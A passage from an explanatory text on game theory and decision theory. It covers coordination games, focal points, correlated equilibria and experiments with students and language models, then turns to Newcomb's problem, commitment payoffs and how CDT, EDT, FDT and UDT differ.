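If Y hunts stag with probability q, X expects 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when q is above 3/4. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and averages 3. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player has a reason to desert a partner who is cooperating. A player who hunts hare does so because she doubts that the other will hunt stag.

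In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but X prefers the opera and Y prefers the football.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. X then expects the same payoff from the opera (2 × 1/3) as from the football (1 × 2/3), and Y is likewise indifferent. They meet four times in nine and average 2/3 each, which is less than either would get by always giving in to the other. X can also guarantee herself an average of 2/3, whatever Y does, by going to the opera one third of the time. If they toss a coin together and both follow the result, each averages 1.5.

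### Choosing by the payoffs

Game theorists have proposed many "refinements" of Nash equilibrium, extra conditions meant to rule out implausible equilibria. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, explains why most refinements don't help in coordination games. They mainly test whether each player would want to play her part in an equilibrium if everyone already expected it, and more than one equilibrium passes that test.

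An exception is the theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988, which uses two principles. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it, so payoff dominance favours stag in the stag hunt. *Risk dominance* compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. Each hunter loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. Hare is risk-dominant because the product of the two hunters' losses is 9 for hare and only 1 for stag. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant act is the one that does better against a player who is equally likely to do either thing, and here hare earns an average of 3 and stag earns 2.

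Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but Harsanyi dropped it in a revised theory in 1995 and relied on risk dominance. A hunter who wants to use either principle therefore has to know which one the other hunter uses. In the other two games, neither principle selects an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, for example, neither equilibrium is better for both players, and the products of the losses are equal (2 × 1 and 1 × 2).

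One argument for risk dominance doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a paper on coordination among language models, cites a 1993 result by Kandori and colleagues: when members of a population adjust to one another but occasionally make mistakes, those mistakes can select the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In the stag hunt above, more than a quarter of the population must switch to hare by mistake before hare becomes the better choice for everyone else, whereas more than three quarters must switch to stag by mistake before stag becomes the better choice.

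Experimenters have also tested payoff dominance on people. The best-known test is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). As Crawford describes it, groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each picked an effort level from 1 to 7. In dollars, a student's pay for a round was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

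Each student earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. A student who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns $0.10. Every outcome in which all pick the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one at 7. The students couldn't talk, but after each round they learned the lowest number anyone had picked.

Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort level. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never lower a student's payoff, and 96% chose 7 by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and had just seen nearly everyone choose 7, but they still didn't trust the whole group to do it again.

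Their caution was reasonable. Suppose a student thinks each of the others will independently pick 7 with probability p and otherwise pick 1. Choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if the chance that *all* of them pick 7 is above one half. That requires p to be above 50% with one partner and above about 95.5% with 15 others.

When van Huyck and colleagues had students play the same game in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. Payoff dominance selects the same choice in all these cases, so it can't explain the difference. Fixed partners may also have picked high numbers to encourage each other, which would have been pointless with a stranger.

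### Focal points and conventions

Heads and tails have the same payoff, but people can still match more often than chance. The economist Thomas Schelling called the solution that stands out to everyone a *focal point*. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described trying out the idea on acquaintances and students. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating, they most often answered Grand Central Terminal at noon. In the heads-or-tails game, 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other chose heads. At those rates, a random pair would match about 58% of the time rather than 50%.

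In another of Schelling's puzzles, three players, A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in some order. They won money only if all three orders agreed, and the player whose letter came first won the most. Of the 16 people who played C, 14 wrote ABC, which put their own letter last.

David Lewis, whose formula for CDT appeared earlier, used focal points to explain how conventions start. For him, an outcome is salient if it "stands out from the rest by its uniqueness in some conspicuous respect" (quoted in *The Role of Salience in Tacit Coordination*), and the players must also expect each other to notice it. Once people have solved a problem one way, that solution stands out the next time. A convention is then a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, such as driving on the left.

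Precedent had a strong effect in a second set of experiments by the Texas group, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). A student's pay now depended on the group's median effort rather than its minimum. In the main version, a higher median was better for everyone, and each student lost money for being far from it. First-round medians differed a good deal between groups. With three minor exceptions, every group then settled completely, within five or ten rounds, on the equilibrium set by its own first median. Most groups had nine students, but groups of 27 behaved the same way.

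In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) brought Schelling's puzzles into the laboratory and paid people for matching. They confirmed that people who are trying to match do so far more often than chance would predict. There are two main explanations. In *level-k* reasoning, a player imagines someone who picks whatever catches the eye, works out the best response to that person, and perhaps then the best response to that response. In *team reasoning*, a player asks what rule would work if both players followed it, and follows it. Both explanations predict heads in Schelling's game, so experimenters must change the payoffs to tell them apart.

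### A tenth of a point

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players coordinated less well when they disagreed slightly about which match was better. They asked students to pick one of two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower or another building. When both players would get the same amount for a match, 90% of 60 students chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get $100 and the other $101, with the roles reversed at the other building, only 60% of 99 did. If the share was about the same in both roles, the chance that two students matched fell from 82% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from tossing coins. The instructions in the web appendix show that the game and its payoffs were hypothetical.

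The pattern held when real money was at stake. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, Van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated an earlier experiment with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. Players chose between options labelled X and Y, and most people find X the more obvious choice. The table shows how often two randomly chosen opponents would have matched.

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Crawford and colleagues | Van Elten and Penczynski |
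|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

The games in the last three rows are versions of the battle of the sexes. In their mixed equilibria, players would match between 44% and 50% of the time, so the obvious label helped very little when payoffs were unequal. In the German experiment, a payoff difference of a tenth of a point (about four euro cents) nearly halved the matching rate, and raising the difference to five points did not lower it further.

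Van Elten and Penczynski also studied how their subjects reasoned. Each student could influence a teammate's choice only by suggesting an option and justifying it in a written message. Three research assistants classified the messages. In the equal game, nearly all the students who reasoned about the other side started from the labels. With unequal payoffs, fewer than 11% of them did, and most started from the idea that people go for their own higher payoff. One student argued that anyone would give in for four cents, that the other side would see this too, and that the team should therefore take X, which paid the other side more. If both sides reason this way, they choose different options and fail to coordinate.

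Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs made people match more often on the obvious label in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones. It is less clear why labels work less well in asymmetric games. A game in which the players prefer different equilibria usually also pays them unequally, so Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, designed one that separates the two. They found that unequal payoffs alone did not stop people from using labels successfully, which suggests that conflict of interest is the more likely cause. Schelling's C players wrote ABC despite a conflict of interest, but that test was small and informal.

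To use a focal point, X needs to share enough background with Y to know what will stand out to him, and to expect that he will be looking for the same thing. She doesn't need a psychological profile of him. Even knowing each other personally doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate, since Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) found that social closeness can help, harm or make no difference in games like these.

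### Shared signals

The players of the battle of the sexes do best on average if they toss a coin together. Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a random device gives each player a recommendation, and no player can gain by ignoring hers as long as the others follow theirs. If the coin toss selects the football, X gets 1 by going and 0 by going to the opera instead. The recommendations can differ, and when each player sees only her own, both can sometimes average more than any mixture of Nash equilibria would give them. This happens in some versions of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve.

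Crawford's example is a traffic light. Two drivers approach a crossing on different roads, and each gets 1 if one goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise. They can't tell their roles apart, so the best they can do by following the same rule is to go half the time, which earns each of them 0.5 on average. If a light shows green to one and red to the other, and both go on green and stop on red, they each earn 1 every time.

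But the light's colors have no built-in meaning. Going on red and stopping on green would work just as well if everybody did it. Ignoring the light is also still an equilibrium, because a driver gains nothing by obeying a light that the other driver ignores. A signal replaces many coordination problems with one, and people can solve that one by law or custom and then reuse the solution.

Players' shared history can also serve as their signal, in place of the light. If two players keep adjusting to the record of each other's past moves, their play can converge to a correlated equilibrium. Aumann proved in 1987 that players who maximise expected utility will be in a correlated equilibrium if their beliefs all come from a shared prior, the probabilities they held before learning anything separately. A shared prior is a substantial assumption, and the prior determines which equilibrium they are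 in.

### Strangers with no labels in common

X and Y may share no culture, history or signal, and may not be sure that they describe the options in the same way. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* (Ballard and Boosey, 2024) models two departments searching for compatible platforms with no common language to describe the game. It therefore considers only equilibria in which both departments use the same strategy.

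Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty *zero-shot coordination*, cooperating with a partner one has never trained with. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues gave a simple example in 2020. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine, but two programs that trained separately will match only a ninth of the time, scoring about 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, shuffles the equivalent options for the program's training partner. The program then learns to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can identify.

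In the stag hunt, the payoffs distinguish the two options, so a rule that ignores labels and aims for the best joint result picks stag. In the heads-or-tails game, such a rule can't average more than 0.5. In the battle of the sexes, the players can tell "my favourite" from "the other one's favourite". If both go to their own favourite with probability p, each averages 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. That is slightly more than the 2/3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium. But mixing evenly isn't an equilibrium, because X would get 1 by always going to the opera against someone who mixed evenly.

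Ignoring labels is a mistake if the other player uses them. In one of van Elten and Penczynski's games, two players each chose one of three slices of a pie. Matching on either of two slices paid each player 6, and matching on the third, which was a different colour, paid each player 5. If players could not tell the two better slices apart, choosing one of them would be worth 3 and choosing the odd one would be worth 5. Only about a quarter of the students chose the odd one, while more than half chose the left-hand slice, which had a dollar sign on it. Given the choices of students in the other role, a student in one of the two roles could expect about 3.4 from the left-hand slice and 1.1 from the odd one.

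Strangers who play repeatedly can set their own precedent. In the heads-or-tails game, they can choose at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then repeat that choice.

The board game Diplomacy gave an early large-scale demonstration of the problem. Seven players control the powers of pre-war Europe, write their moves in secret and reveal them together, and they need each other's help to make progress. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown and colleagues trained a program from scratch by self-play, as others had done for Go. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it did poorly among programs that had learned from human games. Its makers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, and that their program had learned the wrong one for playing with people. Libratus, a poker program Brown had co-written,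 had needed no human data because any equilibrium would do in two-player poker. The following year, a successor to the Diplomacy program that searched for strong moves, with a penalty for departing too far from human play, came first in a tournament with 62 human players.

### Language models as players

Language models learn from human writing, so they might be expected to share human focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put 28 questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham to more than 20 models. They asked each question in three ways. The player had to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match someone else. They scored the answers by the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, which is

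Σ m(m − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given answer, summed over the answers. They multiplied this by the number of options so that questions of different lengths could be compared.

When told just to pick an option, models agreed more than people did, which mostly shows that their habits vary less. When told to match each other, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose the central option in the list, whereas people used cultural cues. When told to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people or better. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, though the experimenters had shuffled the order.

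Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a stag hunt, a battle of the sexes and a focal-point game. The models' coordination rates fell between 0.62 and 0.85, while their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. So a model's willingness to cooperate against its own interest poorly predicts whether it can coordinate. The games ran for five to twenty rounds and the models saw the full history, so some of this success may come from precedent set in earlier rounds rather than from anything the models could use in the first round.

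In the stag hunt in *NetworkGames* (2025), two agents got 5 each if both hunted stag and 1 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got 0. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because it gives both agents the most, and risk-dominant because stag is the better choice whenever the other agent's chance of hunting it exceeds one third. Both of Harsanyi and Selten's principles therefore favour stag, but the agents, language models assigned various personality types, cooperated only 53% of the time on average. "Feeling" types cooperated significantly more than "thinking" types, and earned more.

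Simpler learning programs have done better in some stag hunts. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), simulated agents mostly settled on stag, although some pairings ended on hare or on the mixed equilibrium. In the paper's battle of the sexes game, one type of agent got its favourite equilibrium against every agent that learned, because the learners adapted to it and it didn't adapt in return.

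### Does any decision theory make the choice?

CDT alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt, a causal reasoner hunts stag if she thinks the chance that the other player will do so is above 3/4, but CDT doesn't specify what probability she should start with. Two players can therefore apply CDT correctly and reach either equilibrium. If each puts the probability at 0.6, both hunt hare and get 3, and each sees that hare was the better choice given what the other did. If each puts it at 0.9, both hunt stag and get 4.

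An evidential reasoner hunts stag if she thinks Y reasons enough like her that he is more than 3/4 likely to hunt stag given that she does, even if she would otherwise have expected him to hunt hare. An FDT agent who faces an exact copy of herself also hunts stag. This is an advantage over a causal reasoner who starts out pessimistic. CDT's defenders can also accept this result more easily than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player's act is a best response to what the other actually does. But the advantage depends on how alike the players are, which the rival theories don't determine, just as CDT doesn't determine the probabilities it uses.

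In the heads-or-tails game, two exact copies in identical situations will match if they choose without randomising, because whatever makes one say heads makes the other say heads too. This also works for copies of a causal reasoner. Two FDT agents from different programmers will fail to match if one breaks ties by taking the first option on the list and the other by taking the last. In the battle of the sexes, copies with opposite tastes who can only decide how often to insist on their own favourite again average 0.75 each, half of what a shared coin would give them.

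If there is a coin toss, an updateless agent can adopt the policy of going to the opera on heads and the football on tails. A causal reasoner will follow the same policy if she expects Y to, because once she has seen the coin she knows where he will be. Choosing whole policies for responding to the other player, instead of single moves, doesn't help, because the players then have to coordinate in a larger game, usually with more equilibria. Programs that read each other's code face the same difficulty.

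Better prediction helps only if one player predicts the other and not the reverse. If Y has already settled on tails and X can foresee it, X says tails, which is the right choice under any of the theories. If both are still trying to foresee each other, perfect prediction on both sides is consistent with both saying heads or both saying tails. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can each make a sensible prediction from the other's last step, adjust at the same moment, and end up face to face again.

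## When an opponent predicts your strategy and responds to it

The difficulty in the corridor goes away if only one of the two people predicts the other, and the other knows it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

X has two boxes in front of her. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, Y, has already put the million in B if he expected her to take B alone, and left B empty if he expected her to take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Y has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, and X knows this.

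Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by Howard Sobel that has no boxes. On a Monday, a rich psychologist stops X on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted she would accept it. Whether she has the million is therefore already settled when she chooses. He has made this offer to two hundred people, half of whom accepted, and only one of his predictions was wrong. Refusing the bill corresponds to taking one box.

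Let p be a causal reasoner's probability that box B is full. Taking B alone is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she takes both whatever p is. Y can follow this reasoning as easily as she can, so she expects B to be empty. She still takes both, because $1,000 is better than nothing.

An evidential reasoner uses different probabilities for the two acts. If she takes B alone, it is 99% likely to be full, so that act is worth $990,000. If she takes both, B is only 1% likely to be full, so that act is worth $1,000 + $10,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. Some versions of EDT give the other answer, because a player who already knows which way she is inclined may learn nothing more about the box from her act. (This is the same move as the reply about the smoker's craving.)

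An FDT agent gets the same two figures, because when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, she imagines a different forecast too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still take only B even when she is nearly certain it is full, because her near-certainty depends on her procedure outputting "one box". When she considers taking both, she imagines it giving a different output, in which case B is probably empty.

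Philosophers have never agreed about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### The same problem as a game

Newcomb's problem isn't strictly a game, because the predictor has no stated preferences. We can make it one by giving the predictor, Y, a payoff of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one.

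| | Y fills B | Y leaves B empty |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes only B** | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| **X takes both** | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

Taking both boxes is dominant for X, and Y's best response is to leave B empty. That is the only Nash equilibrium, and it pays X $1,000. This is also her security level, since taking B alone could leave her with nothing.

So ordinary equilibrium analysis gives the causal reasoner's answer, and the reason is general. To check whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, we ask whether either player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. A causal reasoner who knows the other player's strategy makes the same comparison, so in equilibrium each player does what CDT recommends to someone with correct beliefs about the other. Telling a causal reasoner to "play the equilibrium" can't help her in Newcomb's problem, because she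 is already playing it.

Now suppose that Y foresees X's strategy and picks his best response to it. If her strategy is to take only B, he fills B and she gets $1,000,000. Y still earns 1 for a correct forecast, but his move now varies with her strategy, whereas the equilibrium test holds it fixed. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford have similarly argued that the two camps are correctly solving different games.

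### The commitment payoff

Economists have long studied players whose strategies others can foresee, usually under the name of commitment. In a Stackelberg model, the leader commits to a strategy she can't change, and the follower observes it and responds. In the textbook case, a firm sets its output before its rival does, and often earns more than it would if both chose at the same time. A player's *commitment payoff* is the most she can earn by committing first.

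Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates it with a small game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

X gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom, whichever column Y plays. Y's best response to Top is Left, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, where X gets 1. But if X can commit to Bottom, Y will play Right and X will get 2.

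This is Newcomb's problem with smaller stakes. The payoffs match exactly if the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $2 when filled, Top means taking both boxes, and Right means filling the opaque box.

X can do better than 2 by committing to a mix. If she plays Bottom with probability 0.51 and Top with probability 0.49, Right is still Y's best response, and she averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. To find the best mix, we can take Y's moves one at a time. For each move j, we look among the mixes to which j is a best response and pick the one that earns X the most. If x_i is the probability of her move i, and U₁ and U₂ are the players' payoffs, the problem is to

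maximise Σ x_i · U₁(i, j), subject to Σ x_i · [U₂(i, j) − U₂(i, k)] ≥ 0 for every other move k of Y's

Let t be the probability that X plays Top. When t is at least 1/2, Left is a best response for Y. X then averages t, which reaches a maximum of 1 at t = 1. When t is at most 1/2, Right is a best response. X then averages 3t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + t, which reaches a maximum of 2.5 at t = 1/2. Her commitment payoff is therefore 2.5. Y is indifferent at t = 1/2, so X gets the full 2.5 only if he chooses Right, but she can get as close to it as she likes by playing Bottom slightly more than half the time.

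Each of these calculations is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, so the best commitment is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the method in 2006.

By the same calculation, X should take the transparent box half the time in the original Newcomb game, for an average of $1,000,500. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that Y leaves B empty if he expects X to choose at random.

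The extra half point depends on Y predicting X's probabilities but not the outcome of her draw. If he could see which row she drew, he would play Left whenever it was Top, and mixing would only lower her payoff.

### What each theory chooses

Suppose X and Y play Conitzer's game once, and Y has accurately predicted X's strategy and responded to it. A causal reasoner in X's position treats Y's column as fixed. Top gives her 1 more than Bottom in either column, so she plays Top and gets 1. An evidential reasoner treats Bottom as a sign that Y has played Right, so she values Bottom at 2 and Top at 1. An FDT agent assigns the same values because she treats Y's response as depending on her output. An updateless agent makes the same comparison when she asks which strategy looked best before Y acted. These three agents play Bottom, or mix Top and Bottom almost evenly if they can randomise and Y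 can predict only the probabilities.

A causal reasoner can earn as much as they do if she can bind herself before Y makes his forecast. Unlike her later choice of a row, binding herself affects what Y forecasts. By her own formula, she expects up to 2.5 if she binds herself and 1 if she doesn't, so she would pay almost 1.5 for a device that played the game for her. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem, where a causal reasoner would immediately sign a contract that takes effect before the prediction and forces her to take one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the contract is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to her.

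But a causal reasoner has to bind herself in time. In Sobel's version, she will bind herself to refuse the bill if she hears about the psychologist on Thursday, but not if she first hears about him on Saturday, because by then binding herself can't affect the deposit. The FDT agent refuses the bill even if she first hears of the scheme when he stops her on Monday.

Merely announcing a strategy doesn't help either. Conitzer points out that if X says she will play Bottom but can still play Top, she gains 1 by playing Top, whatever Y does. Y anticipates this and plays Left.

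X can also bind herself without a contract or a machine, through any arrangement that makes her choice a cause of the forecast. Suppose Newcomb's predictor meets her a hundred times and always expects her to repeat her last choice. Taking one box now costs her $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the next box B, so a causal reasoner takes one box in every round except the last. Most of what people do to seem trustworthy works this way, and CDT can recommend it.

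The evidential reasoner stops agreeing with FDT and UDT when X can see what Y has done. In a version due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and Y fills B if he predicts that X will leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Once she sees two full boxes, her choice is no evidence about what is in B, so the evidential reasoner takes both, as does the causal reasoner. An updateless agent compares policies and leaves the $1,000 in A behind, even though she can see it. If Y is right 99% of the time whichever policy X has, leaving A behind when both boxes are full and taking it when B is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

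| Theory | Box B opaque | Both boxes visibly full | Would bind herself to one box before the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both | takes both | yes |
| EDT | takes B | takes both | yes, if the boxes will be transparent |
| FDT | takes B | takes B | no need |
| UDT | takes B | takes B | no need |

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that leaving the $1,000 here is the same problem as paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. They also note that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold before looking at the transparent boxes. They find it alarming that a theory of rational choice would make someone pay to avoid true and relevant information.

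### When commitment helps

In a two-player game, the ability to commit never hurts the leader if she can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in her favour. Conitzer explains that the leader can commit to her part of the equilibrium she likes best. Every move the follower uses in that equilibrium is still a best response. Her equilibrium payoff is an average over those moves, so at least one of them must give her that much or more. Because the follower breaks ties in her favour, he chooses a best response that gives her at least her equilibrium payoff.

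Without the assumption about ties, X's payoff may fall anywhere in a range, so von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared whole sets of payoffs. They found that the leader's payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as her Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

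In the battle of the sexes, the players average 2/3 each in the mixed equilibrium and 1.5 each in the correlated equilibrium, where they share a coin. If X can commit and Y sees it, she goes to the opera, he follows her, and she gets 2 and he gets 1. In the stag hunt, committing to stag gives both players 4.

In Aumann's game, X's expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 3, but her equilibrium strategy, an even mix of Top and Bottom, guarantees her only 2. Y prefers Left whenever she plays Top more than half the time. If he foresees her strategy and she plays Top with probability 0.51, he plays Left, and she averages 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 6 = 3.96. This strategy is close to the even mix, but it gives her more than her equilibrium payoff because Y responds to it. A causal reasoner who can't bind herself won't play it, since against Left she would rather play Bottom every time and get 6.

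*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) studies how much a player can gain by committing to a single move or to a mix of moves. In Newcomb's problem, the best commitment pays about a thousand times as much as the equilibrium, and doubling the amount in box B would double that ratio, so the gain has no upper limit. Mixing adds very little there, but in Conitzer's game it raises the commitment payoff from 2 to 2.5.

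### Where commitment gains nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, X's best commitment is her maximin strategy, and by von Neumann's theorem it earns her exactly the value of the game. Committing to a single move can earn her much less. If she commits to "rock" in rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who predicts this can always win by playing paper. A rival theory therefore has no advantage over CDT when a zero-sum opponent predicts strategies, however accurately.

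Something similar happens in *security games*, where a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. These games needn't be zero-sum. Conitzer reports that he and his colleagues proved in 2011 that the defender's best commitment is also one of her equilibrium strategies if guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. A causal reasoner can therefore play that strategy in equilibrium without committing to it first.

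The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most important case for the claim against CDT. With orthonormal's payoffs, suppose that Y foresees X's strategy and plays his best response to it. Defecting is dominant for him, so he defects whatever strategy she chooses, mixed or not. The best she can do is defect too, so her commitment payoff is 30, the same as in equilibrium.

An FDT agent and an updateless agent both defect against this opponent, because each concludes that Y would defect even if her strategy were different. The causal reasoner also defects, and all three get 30.

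The same holds in any game where the follower has a dominant move. He'll play it whatever the leader does, so she does best by playing her best response to it, which puts them in equilibrium. Newcomb's game is different because only X, the leader, has a dominant move. Y's best response depends on X's strategy, so X can influence his choice if he foresees her strategy.

People sometimes describe the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem as the same problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem. In the twin case, the other player's move matches X's. A good forecaster who cares only about his own payoff won't match X's cooperation, because he would give up 20 that he could have had by defecting. Before crediting a rival theory with mutual cooperation, one therefore has to explain why the other player would respond to cooperation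 by cooperating.

### Errors and the cost of looking

Real forecasters make mistakes, and how much this matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose Y is right with probability q, whichever strategy X uses. In Newcomb's problem, the expected payoff is 1,000,000q for taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q) for taking both. The evidential reasoner and the FDT agent therefore take one box when q is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. In Conitzer's game, the expected payoff is 2q for always playing Bottom and 1 + 2(1 − q) for always playing Top, so they prefer Bottom only when q is above 0.75. Below that, all the theories recommend Top.

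Mixed commitments are more fragile. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that when followers are uncertain of the leader's mix, even slightly, the best commitment usually isn't robust, because it normally makes the follower exactly indifferent between responses. In Conitzer's game, an even mix earns X 2.5 if Y plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left.

Suppose Y has watched X's last eleven moves and plays Right if most of them were Bottom. If X mixes evenly, Y plays Left half the time and she averages only 1.5, less than she would get by always playing Bottom. If she plays Bottom four times in five, he plays Right about 99% of the time and she averages about 2.18. She has to accept less than the theoretical maximum to make her strategy easy for Y to infer. In zero-sum games X's best commitment doesn't have this problem, because she gains nothing from influencing Y's choice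 and so loses nothing if she fails to influence it.

The same pattern appears in other games. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if the best commitment is a single move, it forms an equilibrium with the follower's best response, except in games with certain coincidences among the payoffs. So outside those exceptions, a best commitment that beats every equilibrium must be a mix of moves. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) adds that when payoffs are drawn at random, the best commitment is almost surely either a stable single move or an unstable mix, which small deviations in the follower's response can spoil. A player can still get more than the equilibrium payoff, as X does by playing Bottom four times in five, but she should aim a little below the maximum.

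Commitment can also lose its value if Y has to pay to find out what X is doing. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action gives both players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe it. In Conitzer's game, for example, if Y is sure that X will play Bottom, he has no reason to pay to check. But if he doesn't check, X can switch to Top without his noticing, and Y knows that too. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational, for instance if they choose better moves more often but not always. The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer argues that information about an earlier mover is unlikely to become worthless in real applications, so the value of commitment won't vanish either.

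FDT has this problem too. An FDT agent plays Bottom because she thinks Y's response depends on what her procedure outputs. If Y no longer checks her strategy and plays Right out of habit, his response doesn't depend on her procedure, so she plays Top like everyone else. She can count on Y to play Right only if he works out what she would do or has some other reason to keep basing his forecast on her actual strategy.

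### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Causal theorists reply that choosing a strategy in advance and choosing an act are different problems with different answers. X can affect Friday's deposit on Thursday but not on Monday, so we would expect a theory based on what acts cause to give her different advice on the two days.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the reply, a causal theorist can agree that a rational person would, given the opportunity, prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational. He can also distinguish between judging an act partly by earlier mistakes, such as a failure to prepare, and judging it only as a response to the agent's present circumstances. When he calls taking both boxes rational, he means it in the second sense. The philosopher Simon Burgess similarly says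 that anyone who can still influence the prediction should commit to one box and anyone who can't should take both. He adds that nearly all the money depends on the earlier decision.

Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would agree with the causal theorist that a game with commitment is a different game, with a different order of moves and different information. He thinks mixed commitments are also worth studying as solutions to the original payoff table, but largely because this makes the mathematics and computation easier. That is no reason for a player who can't commit to act as though she had committed.

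Yudkowsky and Soares defend that idea. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. Commitments take foresight and may cost money, and an FDT agent gets the same result without them. They add that following CDT would lead a reasoner, given the opportunity, to rewrite her own decision procedure. She would stop following CDT in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any where the prediction has already been made. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes CDT a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Burgess and James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, accept this consequence and say that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

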